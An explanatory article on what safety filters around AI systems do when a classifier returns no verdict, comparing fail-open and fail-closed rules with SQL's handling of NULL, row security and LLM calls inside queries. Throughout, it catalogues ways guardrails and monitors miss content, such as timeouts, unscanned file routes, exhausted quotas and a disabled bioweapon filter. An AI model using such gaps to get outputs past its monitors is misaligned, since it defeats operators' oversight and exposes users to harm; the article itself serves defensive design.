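# What filters do with an unknown safety verdict, from SQL's WHERE clause to AI content monitors

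## Safe, unsafe and unknown: the three results of a safety check

A safety classifier is a program that reads text going into or coming out of an AI system and reports whether that text is safe. Its report on one output is its verdict. A filter then uses each verdict to release or withhold the text. Companies put classifiers around chatbots, coding agents and other products built on large language models because the models' safety training does not stop every harmful answer. Vendors usually sell the classifier and the filter together as a "guardrail", and engineers often call a classifier that watches traffic a monitor.

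A safety check can produce a verdict of safe, unsafe or unknown. The verdict is unknown whenever the result is neither safe nor unsafe, for example because a classifier timed out, crashed, returned text that no program can interpret, or never ran. The filter still has to handle the output. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a WHERE clause always drops a row whose condition evaluates to Unknown, and gives no error. Filters around AI systems have no common rule, and several release the output when the verdict is unknown.

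### Where the check sits and what it triggers

A check can run before the model, after it, or later over stored logs. AISIX, a gateway between a company's applications and the models they call, supports the first two. According to its documentation page, *Guardrail Behavior*, an input guardrail reads the request, and if it blocks the request, the gateway never calls the model. An output guardrail reads the response, and if it blocks the response, the calling program never receives it. On most routes, the program gets an error (HTTP code 422) instead of an answer.

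The classifier may be a specialised model or another call to a general one. The developers of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the British government's website, chose a general model in July 2024. Red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad answers, had found problems that the developers did not believe better prompting could fix. *Output guardrails* (2024) records that they added a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o after the chatbot generates an answer, with one prompt covering everything they wanted to check. Separate calls for each check would have been more transparent, but slower and more expensive. A check built this way sends a network request to an outside company and gets free text back, so it can fail in any way that such a request can.

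A filter often uses a threshold to turn a verdict into an action. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the rules for the Azure OpenAI service as they stood in late 2024. Classifiers grade both the prompt and the completion (the model's answer) as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The customer chooses the grade at which filtering starts, which reduces the four grades to two outcomes, filtered or not filtered. A prompt at or above that grade produces an HTTP 400 error. A completion at or above it normally comes back with no content and with `finish_reason` set to `content_filter`.

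Other actions are gentler. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that if a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's system prompt to steer the response. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops the response entirely, and it may warn or ban the user. In May 2025, Anthropic also described using real-time classifiers that block and more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safeguards. An offline check cannot withhold the answer because the user already has it, but if the check returns no verdict, nobody investigates.

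The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the usual argument for stacking these checks, which is that each safeguard has limits, so a developer might combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. The argument depends on each layer returning a verdict, but a layer that returns none still appears on the architecture diagram.

### How a verdict goes missing

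The simplest cause of an unknown verdict is a timeout. Many filters send the text to an outside moderation service and wait a limited time for the answer. When Lakera Guard, one such service, takes too long, AISIX has no verdict and labels the event `lakera_timeout`.

A service error has the same effect, except that the application does get a reply. The service may be down, or it may reject the call because the customer has sent too many. Google Cloud allows each project 1,200 queries a minute to Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and responses, and calls over a quota usually fail. A busy application can therefore fail to get some verdicts even when every component works as designed.

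An unparseable verdict is a reply from which the program cannot extract "safe" or "unsafe". This happens with guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to judge whether text is safe, because they answer in text. Meta's Llama Guard is supposed to write "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the hazards it found. According to its documentation page, *Llama Guard*, Mozilla.ai's software wrapper for the model marks the result invalid if the reply contains "unsafe" and valid otherwise. The wrapper therefore counts an empty reply or gibberish as valid.

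The judge may also refuse to answer. STORM, a system that researches a topic and writes an article about it, asks a language model whether the user's topic is appropriate and requests exactly "Yes." or "No." Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, found that the code tests only whether the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model refuses to discuss it or answers with a lowercase "no". Models tend to refuse objectionable subjects, so refusals probably cluster on the topics the check is meant to catch.

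Some text is too long for the classifier. Three of Model Armor's filters, including the one for jailbreaks, have a limit of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If such a filter finds a match in a longer text, it reports the match. If it finds none, it returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of `NO_MATCH_FOUND`, because a clean result on text over the limit is weak evidence that the whole text is clean. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* combines the filters' results, with one field for whether anything matched and another for whether all, some or none of the filters ran. The match field uses only two values, so a program that reads only that field cannot detect that a filter skipped the text.

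Finally, the text may travel by a route that no classifier covers. AISIX applies no guardrail to its Files routes, through which applications upload and download files, so a keyword rule that would stop a phrase in a chat message does not stop it in an uploaded file. A text is an unscored output if the classifier never ran on it, as here, or never finished, as in a timeout. A refusal or a garbled reply is different because it comes from a classifier that did finish.

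A classifier can return an unknown verdict even when it is working correctly. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard model of the same name that checks answers while another model is still writing them and labels them safe, uncertain or unsafe. A classifier can also reach an unsafe verdict that the filter never receives. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced such a fault in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building these filters. A pattern detector correctly returned a match, but the framework released the output anyway because nobody had written the code that connected the match to the decision to block.

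### Two rules that agree until a verdict is missing

There are two obvious ways to write a filter. An allow rule releases only what the classifier has confirmed as safe. A block rule stops only what the classifier has confirmed as unsafe. In code the difference is small:

```
allow rule:  release if verdict is safe
block rule:  release unless verdict is unsafe
```

The allow rule and the block rule give the same results as long as every output is judged safe or unsafe, so tests in which the classifier always returns one of those verdicts won't reveal a difference. When the verdict is unknown, the allow rule withholds the output because it wasn't judged safe, while the block rule releases it because it wasn't judged unsafe.

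In a hypothetical run of 1,000 model outputs, the classifier labels 900 safe and 60 unsafe, and returns no usable answer on 40. All 960 safe and unsafe labels are correct. Of the 40 unknown outputs, 10 are harmful and 30 are harmless.

| Verdict | Outputs | Harmful in fact | Allow rule | Block rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 900 | 0 | releases 900 | releases 900 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 60 | withholds 60 | withholds 60 |
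| Unknown | 40 | 10 | withholds 40 | releases 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 | releases 900, withholds 100 | releases 940, withholds 60 |

The allow rule releases no harmful outputs but withholds 30 harmless ones. The block rule releases every harmless output, along with 10 harmful ones, or one in seven of the harmful total, even though the classifier made no mistakes. Which error is worse depends on the application. If the classifier's makers computed its accuracy only on the outputs it scored, they would get 100 percent here and see neither error.

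In older engineering terms, a filter fails open if it releases the output when the check gives no verdict, and fails closed if it withholds the output. Conventional computer security has settled on failing closed. The US government's catalogue of security controls includes the principle, reproduced on myctrl.tools, that a failed component should deny access. Under another control in the catalogue, reproduced on Tenable's *Fail Secure* page, firewalls and similar boundary devices must not let information leave without authorisation when they fail.

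AI products have been less consistent, sometimes even between versions of the same product. In AISIX before version 0.11.0, a guardrail that did not specify the `fail_open` setting let requests through unscanned when its moderation service was unreachable. Since 0.11.0, a guardrail with the same configuration blocks them.

Both rules act on the verdict they receive, which other code may already have changed. Weng and Wang's group describe a case in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. An optional policy check uses a model to assess whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the request to the model fails, or the reply is empty or can't be parsed, the check returns an ordinary `ALLOW`. Two later guards would fail closed, but only if the check raised an error, which it never does.

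Weng and colleagues found this kind of handling to be common. They examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model, and compared the constraints each call needed with the ones the code enforced. They found 146 gaps, across 30 of the systems, where the program responded to an invalid reply by using a default or passing the failure on as a normal result. Many of the calls choose tools or write text and have nothing to do with safety verdicts. When the researchers traced which gaps an attacker could use, 23 of the 146 were technically exploitable, and enforcing the missing constraint would have narrowed the attack in only one of those. The study therefore gives little evidence that this handling is often the main weakness an attack depends on.

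### Released or withheld, recorded or not

People often say that a filter "fails silently", which conflates whether the filter releases or withholds the output with whether anyone can find out that the verdict was missing. In the sense that matters to an operator, a failure is silent if it leaves no error, count or log entry that would reveal the missing verdict.

The questions are independent, and Penserai's *LLM guardrails* shows this in a single setting. The guardrail it documents checks actions before a program carries them out. With `fail_open` off, an error in the evaluator means that the action does not happen, and with `fail_open` on, the action goes ahead. The same error counter rises by one either way. All four combinations occur:

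| | Missing verdict recorded | Missing verdict not recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output released | AISIX with `fail_open` on: the text passes, and the usage record carries the reason | AISIX Files routes: no check runs, and the usage record has no marker for it |
| Output withheld | AISIX with `fail_open` off: the caller gets an error that names the failure | SQL's WHERE clause: the row vanishes without an error |

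The top right cell worries safety teams most, and Anthropic provides a large real example. The company runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's own risk report, those classifiers blocked nothing on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so finding a problem required going back to the raw transcripts.

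Anthropic eventually did that, using a model to scan every human turn. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The harm seems to have been small, but for eleven months the company had no way of knowing that. In February 2026 it published a risk assessment that left out these platforms.

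Liao explains that such gaps can last because the application returns normally, the monitor is still in the configuration, and the logs may even show that some guardrail code ran. He confirmed 18 cases across 11 projects in which safety evidence, or a detector's positive result, failed to reach the point where it was needed. He chose them because he could reproduce them exactly, so they don't indicate how common the problem is. They do show that a monitor can be switched on and still protect nothing, so an operator who checks only that it is on can be falsely reassured.

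Records of unknown verdicts also vary in detail. In one AISIX metric, a fail-closed refusal and an ordinary policy match both have the result `blocked`, so an operator has to check a second label, `error_type`, to tell an outage from a policy decision. In the invented run, an allow rule with only the first label would show 100 blocked outputs, without separating the 60 that the classifier judged unsafe from the 40 on which it gave no answer.

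## SQL: WHERE drops Unknown, CHECK accepts it

SQL has had fixed rules for missing values since its first standard. A database marks a missing value, such as the verdict of a classifier that timed out, with NULL. Most comparisons with NULL produce a third truth value, Unknown, because the missing value could have made the comparison true or false. According to Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL*, even `NULL = NULL` is Unknown, since the two missing values might differ. But a database must still either keep a row or drop it, and either accept a new row or refuse it, and SQL's clauses do not all treat Unknown the same way when making these decisions.

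### The truth tables

AND, OR and NOT all take Unknown as an input. Crunchy Data's *Logical Operators* reproduces the rules for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. PostgreSQL prints Unknown as NULL.

| First input | Second input | AND | OR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | True | True |
| False | False | False | False |
| True | False | False | True |
| Unknown | True | Unknown | True |
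| Unknown | False | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

| Input | NOT |
| --- | --- |
| True | False |
| False | True |
| Unknown | Unknown |

*SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers* (Libkin, 2015) represents True as 1, Unknown as ½ and False as 0. AND then returns the minimum of its inputs, OR returns the maximum, and NOT subtracts its input from 1. The ½ is not a probability, since ten Unknowns joined by AND still give ½.

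The tables work well for stacked classifiers. Suppose two classifiers check each output and the second times out. If the first found the output unsafe, `unsafe_a OR unsafe_b` is True whatever the second would have returned. If the first found it safe, the second might still have found it unsafe, so the result is Unknown and SQL has not yet lost any information.

### WHERE, CHECK and the 40 unknown outputs

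The loss comes when a clause acts on the result. Put the invented run of 1,000 outputs into a table called `outputs`, with one row per output and two Boolean columns, `safe` and `unsafe`. The 900 outputs judged safe have True and False in those columns, the 60 judged unsafe have False and True, and the 40 without a usable answer have NULL in both. Here are three filters that an engineer might write, with the number of outputs each one releases:

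```sql
SELECT id FROM outputs WHERE safe;                -- 900
SELECT id FROM outputs WHERE NOT unsafe;          -- 900
SELECT id FROM outputs WHERE unsafe IS NOT TRUE;  -- 940
```

According to the PostgreSQL manual, a WHERE clause keeps only rows whose condition is True. `WHERE safe` is therefore an allow rule and withholds the 40.

`WHERE NOT unsafe` withholds the 40 as well, although it looks like a block rule. For those rows `unsafe` is Unknown, NOT leaves it Unknown, and WHERE drops the row. The same condition behaves differently in most programming languages. Python programs usually represent a missing value as `None`, and `not None` evaluates to True, so `if not unsafe: release()` releases all 40. An engineer who moves a filter from a database query into application code can therefore make it fail open instead of closed without changing its wording.

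The `IS NOT TRUE` in the last query belongs to a family of tests that always return True or False:

| Test | x is True | x is False | x is Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `x IS TRUE` | True | False | False |
| `x IS NOT TRUE` | False | True | True |
| `x IS NOT FALSE` | True | False | True |
| `x IS UNKNOWN` | False | False | True |

The middle rows are easy to misread because "not true" means false in ordinary speech. In SQL, both `IS NOT TRUE` and `IS NOT FALSE` hold for a NULL value, as MariaDB's *IS NOT* confirms. `WHERE unsafe IS NOT TRUE` is therefore a block rule. It releases 940 outputs, as does `WHERE safe IS NOT FALSE`. Modern SQL notes that these tests are optional in the standard and that some databases lack them. The usual substitute is a CASE expression. Its ELSE branch catches both False and Unknown, so whoever writes that branch decides what happens to the 40 Unknown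 outputs.

A CHECK constraint treats Unknown the opposite way from WHERE. It sets a condition for every new row in a table, and the database rejects a row only if the condition is False. Suppose an application may send only outputs it has first stored in a table called `released`, which has the constraint `CHECK (safe)`. If the application inserts the 1,000 outputs one at a time, the database rejects 60 with an error and accepts 940. Those 940 include the 40 outputs on which the classifier gave no answer, all of which `WHERE safe` would drop.

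Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, confirmed on one of the project's mailing lists that CHECK passes a row whose condition is Unknown, and said that the SQL specification requires this. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* explains that most check constraints therefore will not keep nulls out of a column, but that declaring the column `NOT NULL` will. With `safe boolean NOT NULL CHECK (safe)`, the table accepts 900 outputs and reports an error for each of the other 100.

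Foreign keys have the same gap. A foreign key requires a value in one table to match a row in another, so an engineer could use one to make every released output point to a stored verdict. By default, though, a row with NULL in that column passes, so an output that points to no verdict satisfies the rule unless the column is also `NOT NULL`.

Even the WHERE rule is cautious only when the query selects what to release. Reviewers might fill their queue with this:

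```sql
SELECT id FROM outputs WHERE unsafe;  -- 60
```

The 40 unknown outputs are not in the queue, because `unsafe` isn't True for them. If the application holds back only what is in the queue, it sends the other 940 outputs, including these 40. Similarly, if an outbox holds the whole run, `DELETE FROM outbox WHERE unsafe` removes 60 messages and leaves 940 to go out. WHERE treats Unknown as False, so a query that picks outputs to release fails closed, while a query that picks outputs to stop fails open. A review queue that should include the unknown outputs needs `WHERE unsafe IS NOT FALSE`, which returns 100 outputs.

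### Negation over a subquery

So far, each filter has read the verdict from the same row as the output. Real systems often keep verdicts in a separate table, because several classifiers may judge one output, and a single unsafe verdict should be enough to stop it. The natural way to write that is to release an output if no unsafe verdict exists for it:

```sql
SELECT o.id FROM outputs o
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
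  SELECT 1 FROM verdicts v
  WHERE v.output_id = o.id AND v.unsafe
);                                     -- 940
```

Assume the `verdicts` table has one row per output, with NULL in `unsafe` for the 40. For an output judged unsafe, the inner query returns a row, so EXISTS is True, NOT makes it False, and the outer WHERE withholds the output. For an output judged safe, the inner query returns no rows, so NOT EXISTS is True and the output goes out. For an unknown output, the inner condition is Unknown and the inner WHERE drops the row, so the inner query again returns no rows. According to PostgreSQL's *Subquery Expressions*, EXISTS depends only on whether the subquery returns any rows, so it is False here rather than Unknown. NOT makes it True, and the output goes out.

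So the query fails open even though every WHERE clause in it keeps only True. In `WHERE NOT unsafe`, the value was still Unknown when NOT was applied. Here the inner WHERE has already turned "we don't know whether this is unsafe" into "there is no unsafe verdict", so NOT is applied to an answer that looks definite.

A classifier that crashes may not write a row. Suppose 25 of the 40 unknown outputs have a verdict row containing NULL and the other 15 have no row. The result then also depends on how the query joins the two tables. An inner join returns only outputs that have a matching verdict row. A left join returns every output and fills in NULL where there is no verdict row. An anti-join, which the NOT EXISTS query performs, returns the outputs that have no match.

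| Query | 25 with a NULL verdict | 15 with no row | Total released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner join, `v.unsafe IS FALSE` | withheld | withheld | 900 |
| Inner join, `v.unsafe IS NOT TRUE` | released | withheld | 925 |
| Left join, `v.unsafe IS NOT TRUE` | released | released | 940 |
| Anti-join on unsafe verdicts | released | released | 940 |
| `FALSE = ALL` (the output's `unsafe` verdicts) | withheld | released | 915 |

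The last query releases an output if every verdict on it equals False. ALL returns NULL when a verdict is NULL and no other verdict fails the test, so the query withholds the 25 outputs with a NULL verdict. But ALL is true for an empty list, so the 15 unchecked outputs pass. Adding an EXISTS test for at least one verdict excludes them and brings the total released to 900. With several classifiers, the query has to require a row from each, because one may have written a row when another hasn't.

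The split also makes the obvious monitoring query undercount. `SELECT count(*) FROM verdicts WHERE unsafe IS UNKNOWN` returns 25. To find all 40, an operator has to start from the table of outputs and look for those without a definite verdict.

### One NULL in a NOT IN list

Many programmers would write the same filter with NOT IN:

```sql
SELECT id FROM outputs
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT output_id FROM verdicts WHERE unsafe);
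```

Normally this also releases 940, because the subquery lists the 60 outputs judged unsafe but not the 40. But if a logging fault erased the `output_id` from one of the 60 unsafe verdicts, the list would hold 59 numbers and a NULL, and the query would release nothing.

This happens because SQL treats IN as shorthand for a chain of equality tests joined by OR, as PostgreSQL's *Row and Array Comparisons* explains. For an output that matches none of the 59 numbers, the tests return 59 Falses and one Unknown, which OR combines into Unknown. NOT leaves it Unknown, and WHERE drops the row. The query therefore withholds 941 outputs because of one incomplete log entry, and the database reports only an empty result.

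Modern SQL suggests using NOT EXISTS instead, or removing NULLs from the subquery, which is good advice for most applications. In this filter, either change would release 941 outputs, including the one whose unsafe verdict lost its number. The classifier flagged that output, but neither query can match the verdict to it. NOT IN withholds everything because the missing number could belong to any of the outputs. This is logically correct but makes the service useless, although somebody would soon notice that no answers were going out.

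When there are no unsafe verdicts, NOT IN and NOT EXISTS are both true for every output. A classifier switched off for a day leaves an empty table, so both queries release all 1,000 outputs.

*SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic* (Libkin and Peterfreund, 2023) uses the difference between NOT IN and NOT EXISTS queries as an example of how SQL misleads people. Teaching materials regularly present the two as equivalent. When a table containing 1 and NULL is checked against a table containing only NULL, the NOT IN query returns nothing and the NOT EXISTS query returns both rows.

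### Certain answers

Database theorists have a standard way of saying when a query result is trustworthy despite missing values. Replace each NULL with some actual value, run the query, and repeat for every possible choice of values. The rows that appear every time are the certain answers. In symbols, if D is the set of complete databases that an incomplete database D could stand for, then

certain(Q, D) = ⋂ { Q(D′) : D′ ∈ D }

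If all 40 unknown outputs have a row with a NULL verdict, there are 2⁴⁰ ways to fill in the verdicts, or about 1.1 trillion. The 900 safe outputs pass the NOT EXISTS filter in all of them, while each unknown output fails in half. The filter therefore has 900 certain answers, but SQL returns 940.

SQL can miss answers that are certain, and Libkin showed that it can also return answers that are not. His counterexample has a table R containing 1 and a table S containing NULL, and uses two nested NOT INs to compute R minus (R minus S). The inner query tests whether 1 is absent from S. The result is Unknown, so the inner query returns no rows. The outer query tests whether 1 is absent from that empty result, and returns 1. But if the NULL stood for 2, the correct answer would be empty. Libkin's explanation, which the NOT EXISTS filter also illustrates, is that SQL uses three values to evaluate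 a condition but keeps only two when a subquery returns its rows, and negation then flips the result.

He also proved that for queries built from joins, equality tests, AND and OR, without negation, every complete row that SQL returns is a certain answer. A filter that releases an output if it has a verdict row with `unsafe = FALSE` is such a query. This is probably the paper's most useful result for someone writing a safety filter, because a reviewer can check the condition by reading the query. If the query requires positive evidence of safety and contains no negation, a missing verdict cannot cause a release.

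For queries that do need negation, Libkin proposed classing each candidate row as certainly in the answer, certainly out of it, or unknown, and keeping all three outcomes to the end. Negation leaves the unknown rows unknown. He proved that this procedure returns only certain answers for every query in relational calculus, the logical core of SQL. Applied to the NOT EXISTS filter, it would sort the run into 900 outputs to release, 60 to block and 40 to hand to somebody else. The procedure misses some certain answers, because finding all of them is computationally intractable in general and Libkin wanted a method about as fast as ordinary queries.

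The guarantee assumes that no rows are missing. If 15 outputs have no verdict row, the procedure assumes that no verdict exists for them and releases them, for a total of 915. Libkin separately considers the open-world assumption, under which the real data may include rows that the database lacks. A row's absence from the database then proves nothing, so a NOT EXISTS condition can never be certainly true. The anti-join would release none of the 1,000 outputs, while the query that looks for a positive safe verdict would still release 900. The open-world assumption applies whenever a classifier can crash before writing a verdict.

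A certain answer is an output that would pass whatever the missing verdicts turned out to be. The definition doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right, so a harmful output that it wrongly labeled safe also counts as a certain answer.

### Is the third value worth having?

The database theorist C. J. Date argues in *WHAT’S WRONG WITH NULLS?*, an O'Reilly excerpt from one of his books, that SQL should not have nulls at all. He imagines a supplier in London and a part whose city is NULL, and queries for pairs where the two cities differ or the part's city isn't Paris. Both conditions are Unknown because of the NULL, so SQL evaluates the OR as Unknown and returns nothing. But the part does have a city, and the pair belongs in the result whatever that city is. If it is Paris, the two cities differ, and if it is anywhere else, the second condition holds. Date concludes that a database with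 nulls gives wrong answers to some queries, and that users can't trust any of its answers because they can't tell which are wrong.

His example is the reverse of Libkin's, because SQL omits a row that it should have returned. The equivalent in the run is `WHERE safe OR NOT safe`, which returns only 960 of the 1,000 outputs, although it looks as though it must return them all. An operator who adds up the safe and unsafe outputs for a daily report also gets 960, and nothing in the report shows that 40 are missing. Such an omission only withholds something harmless in a release filter, but in an audit it hides the outputs that most need attention.

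Date's argument assumes that NULL stands for a real value that nobody has recorded. That fits a verdict lost in transit better than an output that no classifier ever read. Removing NULL also would not settle what the filter should do. Suppose the table has one text column, `verdict`, and an engineer replaces its NULLs with the string `'unknown'`. The counts now add up to 1,000, as Date would want. But the existing filter `WHERE verdict <> 'unsafe'`, which used to drop the 40 rows that had NULL, now fails open and releases them, because `'unknown'` is different from `'unsafe'`.

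Libkin and Peterfreund start from a similar complaint but reach a milder conclusion. They proved that SQL could have used two-valued logic and still expressed all the same queries. WHERE ends up treating Unknown as False, so their version makes each comparison with NULL False from the start. They show how to translate any query from one version to the other by adding tests such as `IS NULL`, with the translated query growing at most in proportion to the original. The proof covers the core of SQL, including subqueries, totals and recursive queries. They also proved that, under mild conditions, adding a fourth or fifth truth value would not let SQL express anything more.

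For a safety filter, this means that an explicit test for a missing verdict can do everything the third truth value does. The third value matters only when the engineer forgets to write that test. With `WHERE NOT (unsafe = TRUE)`, today's SQL evaluates the comparison as Unknown for the 40 rows with no verdict, so the query drops them and releases 900. In the two-valued version, the comparison is False for those rows, NOT makes it True, and the query releases 940. Two-valued SQL would therefore be the riskier default for a filter written this way.

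The researchers checked how often the choice matters. Of 121 queries in two standard database benchmarks, 120 satisfy a condition that guarantees the same result under both versions. This is reassuring for ordinary business queries, but less so for safety filters. The condition holds mainly because the columns under a negation in those queries can't contain NULL, whereas a safety filter negates a verdict column that can.

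They also surveyed 57 people, four-fifths of them database practitioners. Where the two versions gave different results, respondents preferred the two-valued output by about three to one. The survey is small, and Libkin and Peterfreund call it preliminary, but it suggests that many engineers reading `WHERE NOT (unsafe = TRUE)` would expect it to return the 40 and would not realize that SQL had been protecting them by leaving those rows out.

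### Row security in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL's row security is the closest thing in SQL to a guardrail because it automatically applies a filter to everyone who uses a table. The table's owner attaches a policy to it, and the database adds the policy's condition to each user's queries. A policy can have a USING condition, which determines which existing rows a user can see, and a WITH CHECK condition, which determines which new rows a user can store.

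Both parts require True, but they differ in what the user hears about it. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* (2026), the manual page for version 18.3, a row for which USING gives false or null is normally just invisible, with no error. A new row for which WITH CHECK gives false or null causes an error, and the database aborts the whole command. WITH CHECK is thus stricter than a CHECK constraint, despite the similar name:

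| Clause | Condition is False | Condition is Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `WHERE safe` | drops the row, no error | drops the row, no error |
| `CHECK (safe)` | refuses the row, error | accepts the row |
| `USING (safe)` | hides the row, no error | hides the row, no error |
| `WITH CHECK (safe)` | refuses the row, error | refuses the row, error |

Suppose the program that sends answers to users reads the `outputs` table under a policy of `USING (safe)`. It can read only 900 rows, so even a badly written query can't release the rest, and the NOT EXISTS filter would now release only 900. But the program also can't count the hidden rows. The database evaluates the policy before the query's own conditions, so `SELECT count(*) FROM outputs WHERE safe IS UNKNOWN` returns 0. A dashboard that connects with the same permissions would show no classifier failures, even when there were some.

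USING sometimes raises an error instead of silently hiding a row. If a program inserts a row and asks for it back, but the read policy would hide it, PostgreSQL raises an error. Some forms of MERGE, a command that combines inserts, updates and deletes, also raise errors. The manual has a table showing which commands filter silently and which raise errors. It was incomplete until November 2025, when Rasheed (2025) added a missing MERGE case and several missing policy checks in *Improve description of RLS policies applied by command type*.

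The protection also depends on settings outside the policy. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that if an owner enables row security but writes no policy, other users see no rows. If the owner writes a policy but doesn't enable row security, the database ignores the policy, and everyone with ordinary access sees all 1,000 outputs. Superusers always bypass policies, and the table's owner bypasses them by default. A program that connects as the owner would therefore release whatever its queries select, despite the policy.

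PostgreSQL's developers recognised that silently hiding rows can do damage, and they give the example of a backup that omits some rows. They address this with a setting called `row_security`. When it is off, the policy still applies, but any query whose results it would have filtered fails with an error. An operator who runs the nightly count of unknown verdicts with the setting off therefore gets either a count over all 1,000 outputs or an error, rather than a false zero.

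## Language models as conditions in SQL queries

In the queries so far, a classifier had already stored its verdict and SQL only had to read it. Several databases now let a query ask for the verdict itself. Snowflake, a company that sells a cloud data warehouse, has a function called `AI_FILTER` that puts a yes-or-no question about each row to a language model and returns a Boolean, so the question can sit directly in a WHERE clause:

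```sql
SELECT id FROM outputs
WHERE AI_FILTER(PROMPT('Is this text safe to show a user? {0}', text));
```

`PROMPT` replaces `{0}` with the text from each row, and WHERE keeps the rows where the answer is yes. Researchers call this a semantic filter. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on running such queries efficiently, defines its result for a table T as

SemFilter(T) = { t ∈ T : y(t) = 1 }, where y(t) ∈ {0, 1} is the model's label for row t

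The definition gives no value for a row that the model failed to label. Model calls sometimes fail, so every product needs a rule for them. Products use four such rules: abort the whole query, return NULL for the row, treat the answer as no, or treat it as yes.

### Snowflake: from an aborted query to NULL

`AI_FILTER` does not return NULL just because the model is unsure. *Cortex AISQL* (Liskowski, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Snowflake runs the function on large tables. A small model scores every row by the probability it gives to "yes". Rows below a lower threshold get a no, and rows at or above an upper threshold get a yes. The system treats rows in between as doubtful and sends them to a larger model, but if the query has used up its budget for that model, the small model's yes or no stands.

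In the researchers' tests on six public datasets, this method was 2.9 times as fast as the larger model alone, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.812 to 0.777. That loss is modest for a search, but a safety team can't find the doubtful rows by looking for NULLs.

The function now returns NULL when it can't process a row. Until recently, Snowflake aborted the whole query if one row caused an error. On the invented run of 1,000 outputs, the query above would have released nothing and shown the engineer an error. This behavior fails closed and reports the failure, but it scales badly. If one call in 10,000 failed at random, a query over 1,000 rows would finish about 90 percent of the time, and a query over 100,000 rows would finish about once in 22,000 attempts.

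Snowflake's *Error handling for Cortex AI Functions* (2025) announced a way round this in December 2025. Aborting remained the default, but an engineer could now tell a session to continue past errors that weren't fatal. Snowflake's *AI_COMPLETE*, the page for a related function, gives the command:

```sql
ALTER SESSION SET AI_SQL_ERROR_HANDLING_USE_FAIL_ON_ERROR=false;
```

A few months later, Snowflake reversed the default with change 2184, which made `AI_FILTER` and most of its other AI functions return NULL on an error. Snowflake rated the change's impact as "Low" and released it in a bundle, on dates listed in *2026_02 Bundle (Generally enabled)* (2026). The bundle was off by default in March 2026 and on by default in April, and administrators could change either setting. From the release of May 8–14, nobody could opt out.

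That seems a fair rating for someone sorting product reviews, who gets a nearly complete answer instead of none. For a safety filter, it depends on which rows the query selects. `WHERE AI_FILTER(...)` with the question "Is this text safe?" now returns 900 outputs and drops the 40 failures without an error. A query that asks "Is this text harmful?" to fill a review queue now misses the 40, as `WHERE unsafe` does, so an application that sends everything outside the queue releases them. Under the old default, the same query aborted, and an application that waited for the queue would have sent nothing.

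Snowflake did add a way to see the errors. `AI_FILTER` takes an optional last argument, `return_error_details`. When it is TRUE, Snowflake's *AI_FILTER* explains, the function returns an object with two fields, `value` and `error`, one of which is NULL. An engineer can use it to keep a record of every row:

```sql
WITH judged AS (
  SELECT id,
         AI_FILTER(PROMPT('Is this text safe to show a user? {0}', text),
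                   TRUE) AS r
  FROM outputs
)
SELECT id, AI_NULL_IF_ERROR(r) AS safe, r:error AS error
FROM judged;
```

This returns all 1,000 outputs, with NULL in `safe` and an error message for each of the 40 failures. The helper function `AI_NULL_IF_ERROR` returns the answer, or NULL if there isn't one. `AI_THROW_IF_ERROR` instead raises the stored error, which restores the old behaviour for that query.

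An operator who turns on the error details is better off than before the change, because the query finishes and the table shows which outputs to retry and why they failed. But the details are off by default, and an operator who leaves them off loses the only warning they had. Snowflake presents easy exclusion of failed rows as an advantage, and its multi-row example of the new argument requests the error details and then discards every row with an error.

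Snowflake has not settled how a failed row should affect the results of `AI_AGG` and `AI_SUMMARIZE_AGG`, which combine many rows into one answer, so it left them out of the NULL rule. A later bundle, 2026_07, extends the rule to two functions that compare texts by meaning. For those functions, Snowflake specifies that fatal errors still stop the query.

### BigQuery: NULL, with an optional limit

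BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, has a similar function called `AI.IF`, which became generally available on April 13, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *BigQuery release notes* (2026). It sends the question to one of Google's Gemini models and returns NULL if the call fails for any reason, such as an exceeded quota or an unavailable model.

Google Cloud's *The AI.IF function* lists identifying suspicious emails among the common uses. A query for that might be:

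```sql
SELECT id FROM emails
WHERE AI.IF(('This email is suspicious: ', body));
```

Suppose a phishing email arrives after the project has used up its quota. The call fails, `AI.IF` returns NULL, and WHERE drops the row. The email is missing from the list of suspicious messages, just as a harmless newsletter would be. If the mail system quarantines only the messages on that list, it delivers the phishing email. A phishing campaign can itself cause this failure by arriving as a burst of mail that exhausts the quota.

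Adding `IS NOT FALSE` after the function call would put emails whose call failed on the list, because that test is true for NULL. Di Leta (2025), in *BigQuery AI Functions Guide*, a tutorial published by the software vendor Paradime, recommends `AI.IF(...) IS NOT FALSE` with a comment that it removes NULL rows, when it keeps them. This mistake would make the email filter safer, but in a release filter that asks whether a text is safe, an engineer who followed the comment would expect to release 900 outputs and would release 940.

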